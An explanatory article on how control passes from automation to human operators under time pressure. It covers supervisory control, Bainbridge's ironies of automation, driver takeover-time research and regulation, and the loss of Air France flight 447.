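# Handing control back from automation to operators under time pressure

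## What happens when automation hands control to a person?

A handover is the transfer of control from automation to a person. For example, a self-driving car reaches roadworks it cannot handle and signals the driver to take the wheel, or an autopilot disconnects and the pilots have to fly. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have studied handovers since the 1970s, at first with pilots and plant operators and later with drivers. Handovers are hard mainly because automation tends to reach its limits at a moment the person did not choose, and the person may then have only seconds to understand the situation and act. Armed forces face the same difficulty with air defenses and drones, where the person taking over may also have to decide whether to fire.

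### Supervisors and loops

Before a handover, the person has usually been doing supervisory control, which means monitoring the automation and intervening when needed instead of controlling by hand. The idea came from space flight. Signals can take minutes or hours to reach a distant spacecraft, so ground controllers cannot steer it in real time, and the engineer Thomas Sheridan proposed splitting control between the people on the ground and the computers on board. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, a US Army Research Laboratory primer on air defense, describe the usual split: people set the goals and the machine does the moment-to-moment work. Sheridan listed five jobs that stay with the operator: monitoring, learning from experience, instructing the computer, planning, and intervening, which the operator of a reliable system does least often.

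Sheridan also distinguished sharing control from trading it. A driver who steers while cruise control holds the speed is sharing control. In a trade, one party replaces the other, as when the operator of a Patriot missile battery switches it from semi-automatic to automatic mode. A handover is a trade in the opposite direction, from the automation to the operator.

The "loop" in "human in the loop" comes from control theory, where it means the circuit of sensing, acting and sensing the result. Military writers use the phrase to describe how much a weapon depends on a person. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) defined three classes. With a human in the loop, the weapon can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it can do both by itself while an operator watches and can override it. With the human out of the loop, it needs no human input.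 Under time pressure, the most important distinction is between "in" and "on", because if the operator responds too late, the first kind of weapon does not fire and the second does.

Driving researchers use the same terms a little differently. Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018), in *The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving*, define them by physical control and monitoring. A driver in the loop controls the car and monitors the road, a driver on the loop only monitors, and a driver who has stopped monitoring is out of the loop. Human Rights Watch similarly treated some weapons that nominally have a human on the loop as out-of-the-loop weapons because the supervision is so limited. A person's formal place in the loop is therefore a poor guide to whether that person could take over. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, grants that the phrase is appealing as a simple description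 of people's part in automated processes, but is wary of the comfort it gives.

### Five kinds of transfer

The easiest case is a planned handover, at a time set in advance. Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, noted that operators of manually controlled plants came into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing.

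A takeover request gives the driver some warning, but the timing depends on the car's situation. The car detects that it is leaving the conditions it can handle, signals the driver, perhaps slows down, and gives up control after a set interval. The driver may be watching a video when the signal comes.

In a sudden disengagement, the automation stops without advance warning. An alarm may sound at that moment, as it did when the autopilot of Air France flight 447 disconnected over the Atlantic in 2009. If there is no alarm, researchers call it a silent failure. The driving experiment in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (2020) graded silent failures by how long the car would take to leave the road if the driver did nothing, a period that begins before the driver knows anything is wrong.

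Sometimes the automation is wrong but detects no problem, so it carries on without alerting anyone, and a person has to intervene on their own initiative. Supervisors of on-the-loop weapons are in this position, as were the Patriot crews in 2003 whose system misclassified friendly aircraft. Unlike an operator answering an alarm, they must first come to suspect that the system is wrong.

In all these cases, control passes to a person, but losing the communication link takes it away. When jamming cuts off a drone's operator, the aircraft can only do what its onboard software allows, which may include finishing an attack. Sheridan's spacecraft had a milder version of this problem because engineers knew the delay in advance and could plan around it.

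### What the person has to do, and in what time

For example, a driver may be reading a phone when the takeover request sounds. The driver has to notice the signal, then look up at the road, the mirrors and the instruments. The driver then has to understand that the lane ahead is closed, a truck is alongside, and the car is still doing 110 kilometers an hour. The driver decides whether to brake or change lanes, acts, and then stabilizes the car, correcting the first input and checking that it had the intended effect.

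Looking and understanding together produce what the field calls situation awareness. Hawley and colleagues give the psychologist Mica Endsley's definition: perceiving the elements of the environment, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what they will do in the near future. Projection is easy to forget, but a driver who has seen the truck and not judged its speed does not yet know whether the gap will be there in two seconds.

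If the steps follow one another, a safe handover has to satisfy a simple inequality:

time budget > notice + look + understand + decide + act + stabilize

The time budget is the time from the takeover request to when the person must be in control. The steps of taking over can overlap (people brake while still looking), and a person whose first guess is wrong has to look again, so the sum of the step times is a planning rule and will not exactly match the measured time.

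Researchers mostly measure takeover time, which is shorter than this sum. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles on automated driving, defines it as the interval from the request to the driver's first conscious input. Mean values in the literature range from under a second to almost twenty. A sufficient time budget is at least as long as the takeover time, and whatever remains is the takeover buffer. If a car allows eight seconds and the driver brakes after three, the buffer is five seconds. In that time the driver has to do all of the stabilizing and gain any understanding they skipped before braking.

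Liang and colleagues find that outcomes improve as the time budget grows beyond the driver's takeover time, but get worse when it becomes needlessly long. One reason is that drivers can mistake a very early request for a false alarm.

The first input is a poor measure of a driver's understanding, partly because of how experimenters detect it. They usually count a steering wheel turned more than about two degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10 percent of its travel. Researchers chose this criterion to exclude reflexes such as putting the hands back on the wheel, which takes about the same time in different scenarios, suggesting that it is largely automatic. But the criterion doesn't distinguish a driver who wrenches the wheel in alarm from one who has checked the mirror. Drivers with less time to take over tend to respond sooner but perform worse because they overreact, so a short takeover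 time can be a sign of a bad takeover.

Merat and colleagues describe driving as three nested loops. The innermost is steering and pedal work, which the driver corrects from moment to moment. The next is maneuvers such as lane changes, which take seconds to minutes, and the outermost is navigation, which takes longer still. The first touch of the wheel shows that the driver has re-entered the innermost loop, but not whether the driver has worked out which maneuver the situation calls for.

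### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, gave the classic explanation of why a competent, well-meaning operator may be unable to satisfy the inequality. Her examples came mainly from process plants, with some from flight decks.

Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983) begins with the designer, who regards the operator as unreliable and automates as much of the work as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. Nobody chose these tasks to suit people's abilities, and they may not add up to a sensible job. The operator must monitor the automation and, when it goes wrong, take over or call someone more experienced.

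Automation hands over control when it can't handle an abnormal process, so operators take over in the hard cases. Bainbridge concluded that the operator who steps in ought to be more skilled and less burdened than average.

Operators' manual control skills deteriorate when automation leaves them unused, especially their timing and their sense of how strongly to respond. An experienced plant operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, while an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target. An expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a novice again. Faults also become harder to diagnose, because when the process swings, the operator cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the last correction was clumsy.

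Operators' knowledge also fades, because people recall more easily what they use often. They learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, and classroom teaching does not replace that experience. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that the next generation of operators would lack those skills.

Even a highly trained operator lacks what Bainbridge called working storage when taking over from automation. This is the running set of predictions and partly made decisions about the process that someone controlling by hand keeps in memory. It takes time to build, so an operator who must act at once acts on minimum information, and can draw on a wider view of the plant only after having time to check and think. This part of the argument is the most relevant to handovers, because simulator practice can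 maintain a skill but can't provide knowledge of what this plant has been doing for the past ten minutes.

Operators who monitor automation cannot keep watching for something that almost never happens, and they cannot check a computer's decisions in real time if it decides faster than they can and uses more variables. Bainbridge's paradox is that automation gives the operator a task "only possible for someone who is in on-line control". Her last irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may require the most spending on training.

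Her advice on when to automate depended on how fast a failure develops. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the machine should do it. If there are several minutes to respond, an operator can work out what is happening. For somewhat faster failures, drilled manual responses may give the operator more time. For failures that unfold within a few seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If engineers could not supply one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

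The paper is a short argument supported by scattered experiments, and some of its premises have better support than others. There is good evidence that unused skills decay. The claim that operators are left with an incoherent set of tasks is a criticism of design practice, and a better designer could in principle avoid the problem. Still, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a 2012 review, found that the ironies remained even though technology had become faster and more reliable. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) go further and apply the idea to the discipline's own remedies. In their view, these remedies, including training and procedures, can also worsen the problem they are meant to solve.

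### Does more automation make its failures worse?

Bainbridge's argument suggests the testable prediction that the more the automation does, the worse people will perform when it stops. Automation can do more in two ways, which slides hosted by NASA illustrate with an aid that helps pilots avoid collisions. The aid can show all nearby aircraft or only the most threatening one. It can then suggest options, such as climbing or turning left, or simply order a climb. Stricter filtering raises the level of automation, while moving from assessing the situation to choosing the action adds a later stage. Researchers combine level and stage into a single measure, the degree of automation.

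In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarize their earlier meta-analysis of 18 experiments. With a higher degree of automation (DOA), people performed better and had a lower workload while the system worked. When it failed, they performed worse, and their situation awareness was poorer. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. They concede that the 18 studies included few real operators in complex settings.

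Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, had 204 students manage simulated air traffic. For half of them, the automation highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student judged which pairs would come too close and separated them. For the other half, the automation resolved these conflicts itself. In both groups it handled 24 conflicts correctly and missed six. Students with the higher degree of automation took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the missed conflicts, though they did not resolve significantly fewer. That is a long delay if an operator has only ten seconds to act. The other group had been separating aircraft by hand throughout, so they never really left the task, which illustrates on a small scale Bainbridge's point about practice and working storage.

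Griffiths and colleagues found that when students reported a higher workload than was normal for them, they became less likely to catch the conflicts that the automation missed. This adds to the usual account, in which operators do worse because they are idle and disengage.

The main challenge came from *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020), in which licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scope nuclear power plant simulator. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, and performance did not drop as expected when the automation failed. In an earlier exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning had argued that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so laboratory results from simple systems do not necessarily apply to complex ones. An older hint of this appears in Bainbridge's paper, which cites a study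 where people controlled a single loop better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a cockpit simulator.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not tested their claim. The automation, a computerized system that guided crews through procedures, never failed, but a valve in the plant did. An aid that keeps working might well help a crew deal with a broken valve, and more automation might help more. They also objected that the awareness measure tested whether operators knew which readings were important, not whether they knew the current values. Each condition had only eight crews, perhaps too few to reveal a difference, and the crews' own ratings pointed toward the lumberjack effect. Wickens and colleagues left open whether the effect holds for complex work.

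The objection about the valve is the strongest, and it determines how far the nuclear result applies to handovers. In a handover, the automation that the person was relying on stops. The students' task matches this more closely, even though the licensed crews are much more like the people who would take over in practice. No experiment in this exchange tests how expert operators respond to losing the automation itself.

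The debate has since moved to what counts as an automation "failure". *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) uses three aviation safety events to argue that too narrow a definition leaves out important cases, while too broad a definition also weakens the models. In *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*, Mumaw (2024) blames much of the problem on what the interface showed the crew. In his aviation examples, the flight crew had an incomplete or wrong understanding of what the automation was doing. He wants the interface to show the automation's current targets, its limits, whether it is nearing a boundary and how to intervene. A pilot who can see that it is nearing a boundary can start working out what is happening before the autopilot disengages.

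## How long do drivers need to take over from an automated car?

Most measurements of handover times come from driving, because simulators can safely put many volunteers through the same emergency. On average, drivers in these experiments brake or steer about three seconds after a takeover request. But some take more than twenty seconds when they aren't rushed, and many of the quick responses are poor, so the average alone isn't enough to decide how much warning a car should give.

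Takeover time also depends on what the driver was doing beforehand. The engineering society SAE International grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5, and handover research mostly concerns Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 (partly automated) car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. A Level 3 (conditionally automated) car lets the driver read or watch a film until it issues a takeover request. Most experiments have simulated Level 3, although Level 2 is far more common on the road.

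### The standard experiment

*Take over!* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that many later researchers copied. Thirty-two BMW employees sat in a moving simulator that drove itself at 120 km/h in the right-hand lane of a three-lane freeway. The experimenters told them that the automation was flawless and that they didn't need to watch it unless it asked them to take over. The drivers worked on a visually demanding task on a tablet or a screen in the center console. After about 15 minutes, the vehicle ahead swerved aside and revealed a crash blocking the lane, just as a tone sounded and an icon appeared on the dashboard. The crash was five seconds away for half the drivers and seven for the rest. The middle lane was empty, so they could stop or go around. Another 17 people drove the same route by hand and got no warning.

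According to figures in Liang and colleagues' review, drivers given five seconds to take over made their first deliberate input after 2.1 seconds on average, and drivers given seven seconds did so after 2.9. This left takeover buffers of 2.9 and 4.1 seconds. Drivers used about 0.8 of the two extra seconds before acting and had the other 1.2 for the maneuver.

Many of the maneuvers were poor. Only a minority of drivers looked over their shoulder before changing lanes, so some might have hit a car in their blind spot. Among drivers given five seconds of warning, three made unnecessary full stops or swerved onto the hard shoulder. Peak acceleration, a measure of how hard a driver brakes or swerves, averaged 6.8 m/s² in that group and 2.9 m/s² among people driving by hand. With seven seconds of warning, the averages were 5.7 and 1.8 m/s², so even these drivers maneuvered about three times as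 hard as people who had been driving all along.

Gold and colleagues concluded that drivers react faster but generally worse when given a shorter warning. Their evidence that automation harms the maneuver is stronger than their evidence that a five-second warning is worse than a seven-second one. After exclusions, they had 28 drivers who had used automation, and the difference in acceleration between the two warning times was not statistically significant. Seven seconds nevertheless became the usual warning time in later experiments, even though drivers given seven seconds still performed visibly worse than manual drivers.

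### Takeovers without a deadline

Drivers can also take over when nothing is wrong, for example when leaving the freeway at a planned exit. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, found little research on such cases. They asked 26 drivers to read a newspaper or monitor the system, then prompted them to resume control when there was no danger. Takeover times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. Drivers who were reading took longer, and their times varied more.

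In *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues report that removing the time pressure added 2.1 to 3.5 seconds to the median takeover time, depending on what the driver had been doing. The University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) advises designers to look at the range of takeover times as well as the average.

A driver who took 25 seconds to take over could probably have done so sooner. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) distinguish how fast drivers can intervene from how fast they are motivated to, a distinction taken from research on ordinary braking. People with time to spare check the mirrors and adjust their seating position before they touch the controls. Measured takeover times therefore depend on both what drivers can do and what they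 think the situation demands, so a long time may mean that the driver was being careful.

### What lengthens takeover time

Zhang and colleagues assembled the largest set of measurements, 520 mean takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. These means averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment in which the takeover request was a sixty-second countdown. People who only had to brake at a bright red stop sign took less than a second.

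To find out what causes the differences, they compared pairs of conditions within the same study, so that the drivers, simulator and road stayed the same or nearly so. They then averaged the differences between the paired conditions, in seconds.

| What changes | Average increase in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| The takeover request is only visual, instead of a sound or vibration* | 1.41 s |
| The time budget is long instead of short | 1.35 s |
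| The driver is holding a device | 1.33 s |
| The driver's eyes were closed beforehand* | 1.19 s |
| It is the driver's first takeover instead of the second | 1.00 s |
| There is no takeover request at all | 0.58 s |
| The driver cannot anticipate the request* | 0.54 s |
| There is other traffic* | 0.49 s |
| The driver is looking at something else, with hands free | 0.29 s |

*Five or fewer studies.

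Holding a device delays takeover much more than looking at one does. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which drivers needed longer to move their arms from the task to the controls than to notice and understand the takeover request. Tasks that involved only listening or thinking had no clear effect on takeover time.

They also fitted a statistical model to all 520 means. Because it works on the logarithm of takeover time, each factor multiplies the time instead of adding a fixed number of seconds. The model starts from an urgent takeover at Level 3, with an audible request and a driver who is looking at something else with free hands. It predicts 2.15 seconds for this case. Holding a device multiplies that by 1.26, and having to take account of other road users multiplies it by 1.20. For a driver holding a phone in traffic, this gives:

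2.15 × 1.26 × 1.20 ≈ 3.3 seconds

If the situation is not urgent, the time rises by another 59 percent, to a little over five seconds. The model's estimate for a handheld device in the baseline case is about half a second, well below the 1.33 seconds in the table. The estimates agree more on the direction of the effects than on their size.

Age had no consistent effect on takeover time, although some studies compared groups with average ages as far apart as 23 and 67. This may be because older drivers react more slowly but take over promptly out of caution. Liang and colleagues' review cites one experiment in which older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds, against 3.61 for younger ones, and another that found no difference between the age groups. In the second experiment, dense traffic raised the young drivers' average from 2.58 to 3.52 seconds even when they had no other task.

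### Why a fast takeover can be a bad one

Urgency is among the strongest influences on takeover time, mostly because it makes drivers skip steps. A driver with five seconds drops the mirror check first, then the comparison between braking and changing lanes. Gold and colleagues saw fewer glances at the mirrors and more braking when the warning was shorter. They interpreted the braking as an attempt to gain time. Slowing down postpones the decision about where to steer, but it also endangers anyone following.

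A more recent experiment at Delft University of Technology distinguished the speed of a takeover from its quality. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), 57 drivers each took over nine times in a fixed simulator. The car drove at 100 km/h on a two-lane motorway and requested each takeover when it was seven seconds from a collision site that the driver had to steer around. The nine scenarios combined three levels of traffic (0, 10 or 20 vehicles per kilometer) with three levels of a memory task, in which the driver compared the position of a blue box with its earlier positions.

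Every driver avoided a crash. Seven seconds was enough to change lanes comfortably on an empty road, but it was tight in traffic. In denser traffic, drivers came closer to a collision, braked harder and turned the wheel further. They also felt less satisfied and more at risk. The harder memory task brought them closer to a collision too, but did not make them brake or steer significantly harder.

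In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025) analysed 466 takeovers from this experiment to find what predicts a good one. Drivers with better situation awareness responded sooner, especially in their reflexive actions. The quality of the takeover depended more on spare capacity, the margin by which a driver's ability exceeds what the task requires. A driver can thus know what is happening and react promptly, yet handle the car badly because the situation is too demanding. Part of the evidence is weak because drivers rated their own capacity after each takeover, and a fright during the takeover may have lowered their ratings.

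### Why the mean is a poor basis for a time budget

If a car allowed exactly the average takeover time, a large share of drivers would not yet have touched the controls when time ran out. Crashes come from the slowest takeovers, which can take much longer than average because response times have a lower limit of a few tenths of a second but no upper limit.

The lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a normal bell curve, is a common way to describe such data. Suppose that takeover times have a mean of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5. That much spread is realistic, since the young readers who averaged 3.61 seconds had a standard deviation of 1.79. The two parameters of the curve are then:

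σ² = ln(1 + (1.5/3)²) ≈ 0.223, so σ ≈ 0.472

μ = ln(3) − σ²/2 ≈ 0.987

The time by which a given share of drivers has responded is exp(μ + zσ), where z is the standard normal quantile for that share. This gives 5.8 seconds for 95 percent of drivers (z = 1.645) and about 8 seconds for 99 percent (z = 2.326). The slowest 1 percent of drivers therefore take more than two and a half times as long as the average.

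The same curve gives the share of drivers who would fail at different time budgets. The last column assumes that drivers also need a four-second takeover buffer to complete the maneuver.

| Time budget | Drivers who have not yet acted | Drivers with less than 4 s left after acting |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 9% | 98% |
| 7 s | 2% | 41% |
| 10 s | 0.3% | 4% |
| 12 s | 0.1% | 1% |

If a manufacturer's cars issued 100,000 takeover requests in a year, about 2,100 drivers, or roughly two percent, would still not have acted after seven seconds. Many more would have acted but then had to hurry.

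These percentages illustrate the arithmetic and are not a forecast for any real car. Another curve with the same mean and standard deviation would give different figures for the slowest drivers, for whom there is the least data. Drivers also take over faster when they can see that time is short, and the curve does not cover drivers who have fallen asleep. Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with a longer mean also have a wider spread (a correlation of 0.82), so the mean gives some indication of how long slow drivers take. They still declined to recommend a safe time budget from their data, and asked researchers to publish the time of every takeover instead of only the mean and standard deviation.

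### How large should the buffer be?

Researchers who tested particular time budgets have recommended anything from 5 to 15 seconds. In their review, Liang and colleagues averaged the results of ten of these studies and got a takeover time of 2.65 seconds and a buffer of 6.00 seconds, so the buffer would take up more than two thirds of the time budget. But the buffers ranged from about 4 to about 12 seconds, and the studies had different aims. One team found that four seconds was the shortest time that kept collisions below a preset rate. In another study, older people preferred a 45-second time budget to a 15-second one, which is a judgment about comfort.

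The suitable amount of time also depends on speed. One group in the review judged seven seconds suitable between 100 and 130 km/h but too long at 80 km/h. This is one reason Liang and colleagues favor an adaptive time budget, in which the car predicts how long this driver will need in this situation and adds a buffer.

Their Delft experiment produced a first version of such a rule. Drivers braked more gently, steered less sharply and felt safer as the buffer grew, up to about five or six seconds. Most said they would have liked more than seven seconds. From the drivers' answers, Liang and colleagues derived a buffer of 6.35 seconds for a predicted takeover time of up to three seconds, and 5.30 seconds for a longer one. Time budgets set this way predicted the drivers' stated preferences with an average error 13 percent lower than the fixed seven seconds did.

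The rule needs more testing before anyone builds it into a car. The experimenters never varied the time budget, so a driver had a long buffer only by responding quickly. Quick drivers may be better drivers or may have had an easier scene, so the experiment does not show whether the longer buffer itself helped. Nor did anyone drive with an adaptive time budget, because the researchers computed it afterwards. The rule also oddly gives some slower drivers less time. A driver with a predicted takeover time of 3.0 seconds gets 9.35 seconds in all, but one at 3.1 seconds gets only 8.40.

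Prediction also requires advance warning. A car may have data on roadworks a kilometer ahead, but not on a vehicle in front that is about to brake suddenly. In *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Liang (2026) limits the method to planned, low-urgency takeovers and calls for automatic fallbacks in sudden cases. Bainbridge reached the same conclusion about fast failures in industrial plants.

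### What happens on real roads

Only five of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis used a real car. The review by Liang and colleagues includes 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers' road tests in California, which took an average of 1.14 seconds, less than half the figure from the simulators. These were tests of systems still in development, and the people behind the wheel were there to watch for trouble, so the result doesn't show that ordinary drivers are faster than the experiments suggest.

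Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers from recordings of everyday driving by 364 drivers in 99 models of car. They removed those in which the driver took over only to turn, change lanes or stop at a light, and kept 6,206 in which the car was staying in its lane or following another vehicle. All the cars were at Level 2, so drivers were supposed to watch the road throughout. The United Nations regulation on such driver assistance leaves responsibility for driving with the driver.

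The study does not provide takeover times, because in most cases no request marked the start. In 65.6 percent of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act while the system was still on, and that action often switched it off. The median gap between the start of the driver's action and the system switching off was 0.08 seconds.

Wang and Zhou instead measured how the danger developed, using the time to collision, which is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In 2,031 cases the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation disengaged. In 78.5 percent of them, the time to collision reached a lower minimum in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after disengagement. Wang and Zhou estimated the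 median time until the conflict was over at about 2.1 seconds, and roughly a quarter of conflicts had not ended after five seconds.

Physics accounts for some of this. Suppose that the gap is 40 meters and closing at 10 meters per second, which makes the time to collision 4 seconds. If neither vehicle changes speed, a second later the gap is 30 meters and the time to collision 3 seconds. It starts to rise only when the rear car is slowing faster than the one ahead by more than the square of the closing speed divided by the gap:

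10² / 40 = 2.5 m/s²

Until the braking reaches that level, the situation keeps getting worse even though the driver has already reacted. Wang and Zhou's data show that the danger usually peaks after the transfer of control, even with drivers who should have been watching. A driver who has to look up from a film first would need that recovery time on top of the takeover time. The 78.5 percent figure does not show that taking over made the road more dangerous, because drivers tend to intervene when a conflict is already growing, and Wang and Zhou cannot tell what would have happened if the automation had stayed on.

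### What simulators cannot show

Some drivers may respond more slowly in a simulator because they are in no real danger. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the direction of an effect on takeover time is more likely to carry over to the road than its size.

The bigger difference may be how often requests come. The Delft drivers received a request within a minute of each start, nine times in a row. In 92 of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis, the same people took part in more than one condition, and drivers took over about one second faster the second time than the first. The owner of a reliable car might drive for months between requests and half forget what the sound means. An experiment lasting an afternoon can't measure the effect of such long gaps, so the published times are probably too short.

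The averages also leave out the worst cases. Sometimes a participant did not respond at all, so there was no takeover time to include. Most of the data also don't account for drowsiness or alcohol, because few experimenters recorded or varied them.

### What the rules require

UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping systems, was the first international rule for cars that take over driving from a person. It came into force in January 2021 (United Nations, 2020) and at first covered speeds up to 60 km/h. Amendments that took effect in January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and added lane changes, according to GlobalAutoRegs' database entry *UN R157*.

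In the regulation, a takeover request is called a transition demand. When the car issues one, it must also switch off any built-in display the driver was using for something other than driving. The car keeps driving while it waits for the driver to respond. If the driver does not, it carries out a minimal risk maneuver, which normally means slowing to a stop. The car must wait at least ten seconds after the start of the transition demand before beginning this maneuver, but it may begin at once if the car or the system has a severe failure.

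In the simulator experiments, a driver who did nothing for seven seconds would hit the wreck. Regulation 157 requires the system to handle every situation while it is active, including failures, so a driver who doesn't take over within the ten seconds should end up in a stationary car. Stopping on a motorway carries its own risk, but it is much safer than a collision. At 130 km/h the car travels about 360 meters in ten seconds, compared with 167 meters at the original limit of 60 km/h.

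The minimal risk maneuver protects drivers who respond too late, but it does little for those who respond too soon, because the driver can override the system at any time. A driver who grabs the wheel after two seconds without checking the next lane ends the automation's protection with eight seconds left, and the experiments suggest that such hasty takeovers are common.

Honda, BMW and Mercedes-Benz are among the few manufacturers that have offered customers a conditionally automated car. Liang and colleagues note that the Mercedes system gives the driver ten seconds to take over. On the illustrative curve, nearly all drivers would act within that time, but about one in 25 would take more than six seconds, leaving less than four.

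Newer UN rules cover more than lane keeping. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving on June 24, 2026. They consist of a global technical regulation and a parallel UN Regulation, to be numbered 185. The UN Regulation is not yet in force. Governments have six months to object to the draft, which the UN received on July 28 (United Nations, 2026), so it can take effect no earlier than late January 2027.

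The new approach relies on the manufacturer's evidence. According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the technical regulation requires a manufacturer to run a safety management system, test the car in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and monitor it after sale. The manufacturer must also write a safety case, a documented argument that the system can perform the whole driving task safely. If the car relies on a person as its fallback, the safety case would presumably have to cover how long that person needs to take over, including the slow responders whom a mean leaves out. The rules also allow for vehicles with no such person, according to *The UN GTR for ADS* by AUTOCRYPT, a vehicle security company. Such a car must always reach safety by itself, so it has no driver takeover time to consider.

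## Why did the crew of Air France 447 lose control after the autopilot disconnected?

Airline pilots train for handovers, work in pairs and, in cruise, usually have more time than a driver to sort out a problem. On June 1, 2009, the autopilot of Air France flight 447 disconnected over the Atlantic. A continuous stall warning began 46 seconds later, more than four times the ten seconds that UN Regulation 157 gives a driver to take over. One pilot took the controls almost at once, yet the aircraft stalled and fell into the sea, killing all 228 people on board.

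The pilot who took over pulled the nose up, and nobody in the cockpit recognized the stall that followed. Startle may explain the first abrupt inputs, but misleading displays, gaps in training and poor coordination probably mattered more during the rest of the flight.

### The last four and a half minutes

The fullest account is the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French authority that investigates civil aviation accidents. The BEA aims to improve safety and leaves questions of blame to the courts. The report's reconstruction relies on the flight data and cockpit voice recorders, which searchers recovered from the seabed 23 months after the crash.

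The Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet (about 10,700 meters) on a night flight from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The captain had gone on a rest break less than ten minutes earlier, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. The one flying had 2,936 flying hours, 807 of them on the A330, and the one monitoring had 6,547, including 4,479 on the A330.

An aircraft measures its airspeed with Pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that register the pressure of the oncoming air. Ice crystals probably blocked all three of the A330's probes. The speed on the left-hand display dropped from about 275 knots to 60 (510 to 110 km/h), although the aircraft had not slowed down. Without consistent speed readings, the autopilot disconnected, and the automatic thrust control disconnected soon after.

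The same fault changed how the aircraft responded to its pilots. On an A330, the sidestick sends signals to computers, which move the control surfaces according to a set of rules called a control law. A wing stalls, or loses much of its lift, when it meets the air at too large an angle. The normal law limits this angle, called the angle of attack, so a pilot can hold the stick fully back without stalling. The loss of airspeed data switched the aircraft to an "alternate" law, which replaces this protection with a warning and changes how the aircraft responds in roll.

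| Time after disconnection | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The pilot flying takes the controls |
| 5–8 s | Two brief stall warnings sound |
| 11 s | The monitoring copilot announces that they have lost the speeds |
| 22 s | The monitoring copilot tells the pilot flying to go back down |
| 31 s | The left-hand speed display recovers and shows 223 knots |
| 44 s | The nose has come back down to just over 6 degrees |
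| 46 s | A continuous stall warning begins and lasts 54 seconds |
| 97 s | The captain returns to the cockpit |
| 263 s | The aircraft hits the sea |

As the autopilot disconnected, a gust rolled the aircraft to the right. The pilot flying moved the stick from side to side, almost as far as it would go, and also pulled it back. In ten seconds the nose rose to 11 degrees above the horizon, and the aircraft was soon climbing at up to 7,000 feet per minute. Engines cannot sustain such a climb at that height, so the aircraft was trading its speed for altitude. At Mach 0.8 its true speed was about 237 meters per second. A climb of 3,000 feet (914 meters), roughly what it gained in the end, would reduce that to:

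√(237² − 2 × 9.81 × 914) ≈ 196 m/s

This would be a loss of about a sixth even if the engines had fully offset the drag. They did not, because the automatic system had reduced thrust slightly just before it disconnected, leaving it too low even for level flight.

The monitoring copilot noticed the climb. *Sustained Stall* (Lacagnina, 2012) reports that he said "go back down" twice and that the pilot flying lowered the nose. The climb slowed to 700 feet per minute, according to *Safety Investigation into the accident on 1 June 2009* (BEA, 2011). The aircraft was slow and close to its limits but still flying. Then the nose rose again and the continuous stall warning began. The pilot flying set maximum thrust and kept pulling back. Less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft had left its flight envelope, the range of speeds, heights and angles in which it can fly under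 control.

The aircraft peaked at about 38,000 feet and began to fall. By the time the captain came back, it was dropping at around 10,000 feet per minute and its angle of attack was over 40 degrees. The stall warning stopped within seconds of his return, even though the stall had become worse. The computers treat the angle of attack as invalid when all three measured speeds are below 60 knots, and the warning cannot sound without a valid angle. About half a minute later, the pilot flying lowered the nose, which made the readings valid and set off the warning again. He appears to have responded to it at least twice by pulling back, which silenced it. In the last recorded second, the nose pointed 16 degrees up while the aircraft fell at 55 meters per second, about as fast as it was moving forward.

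### What BEA established and what it inferred

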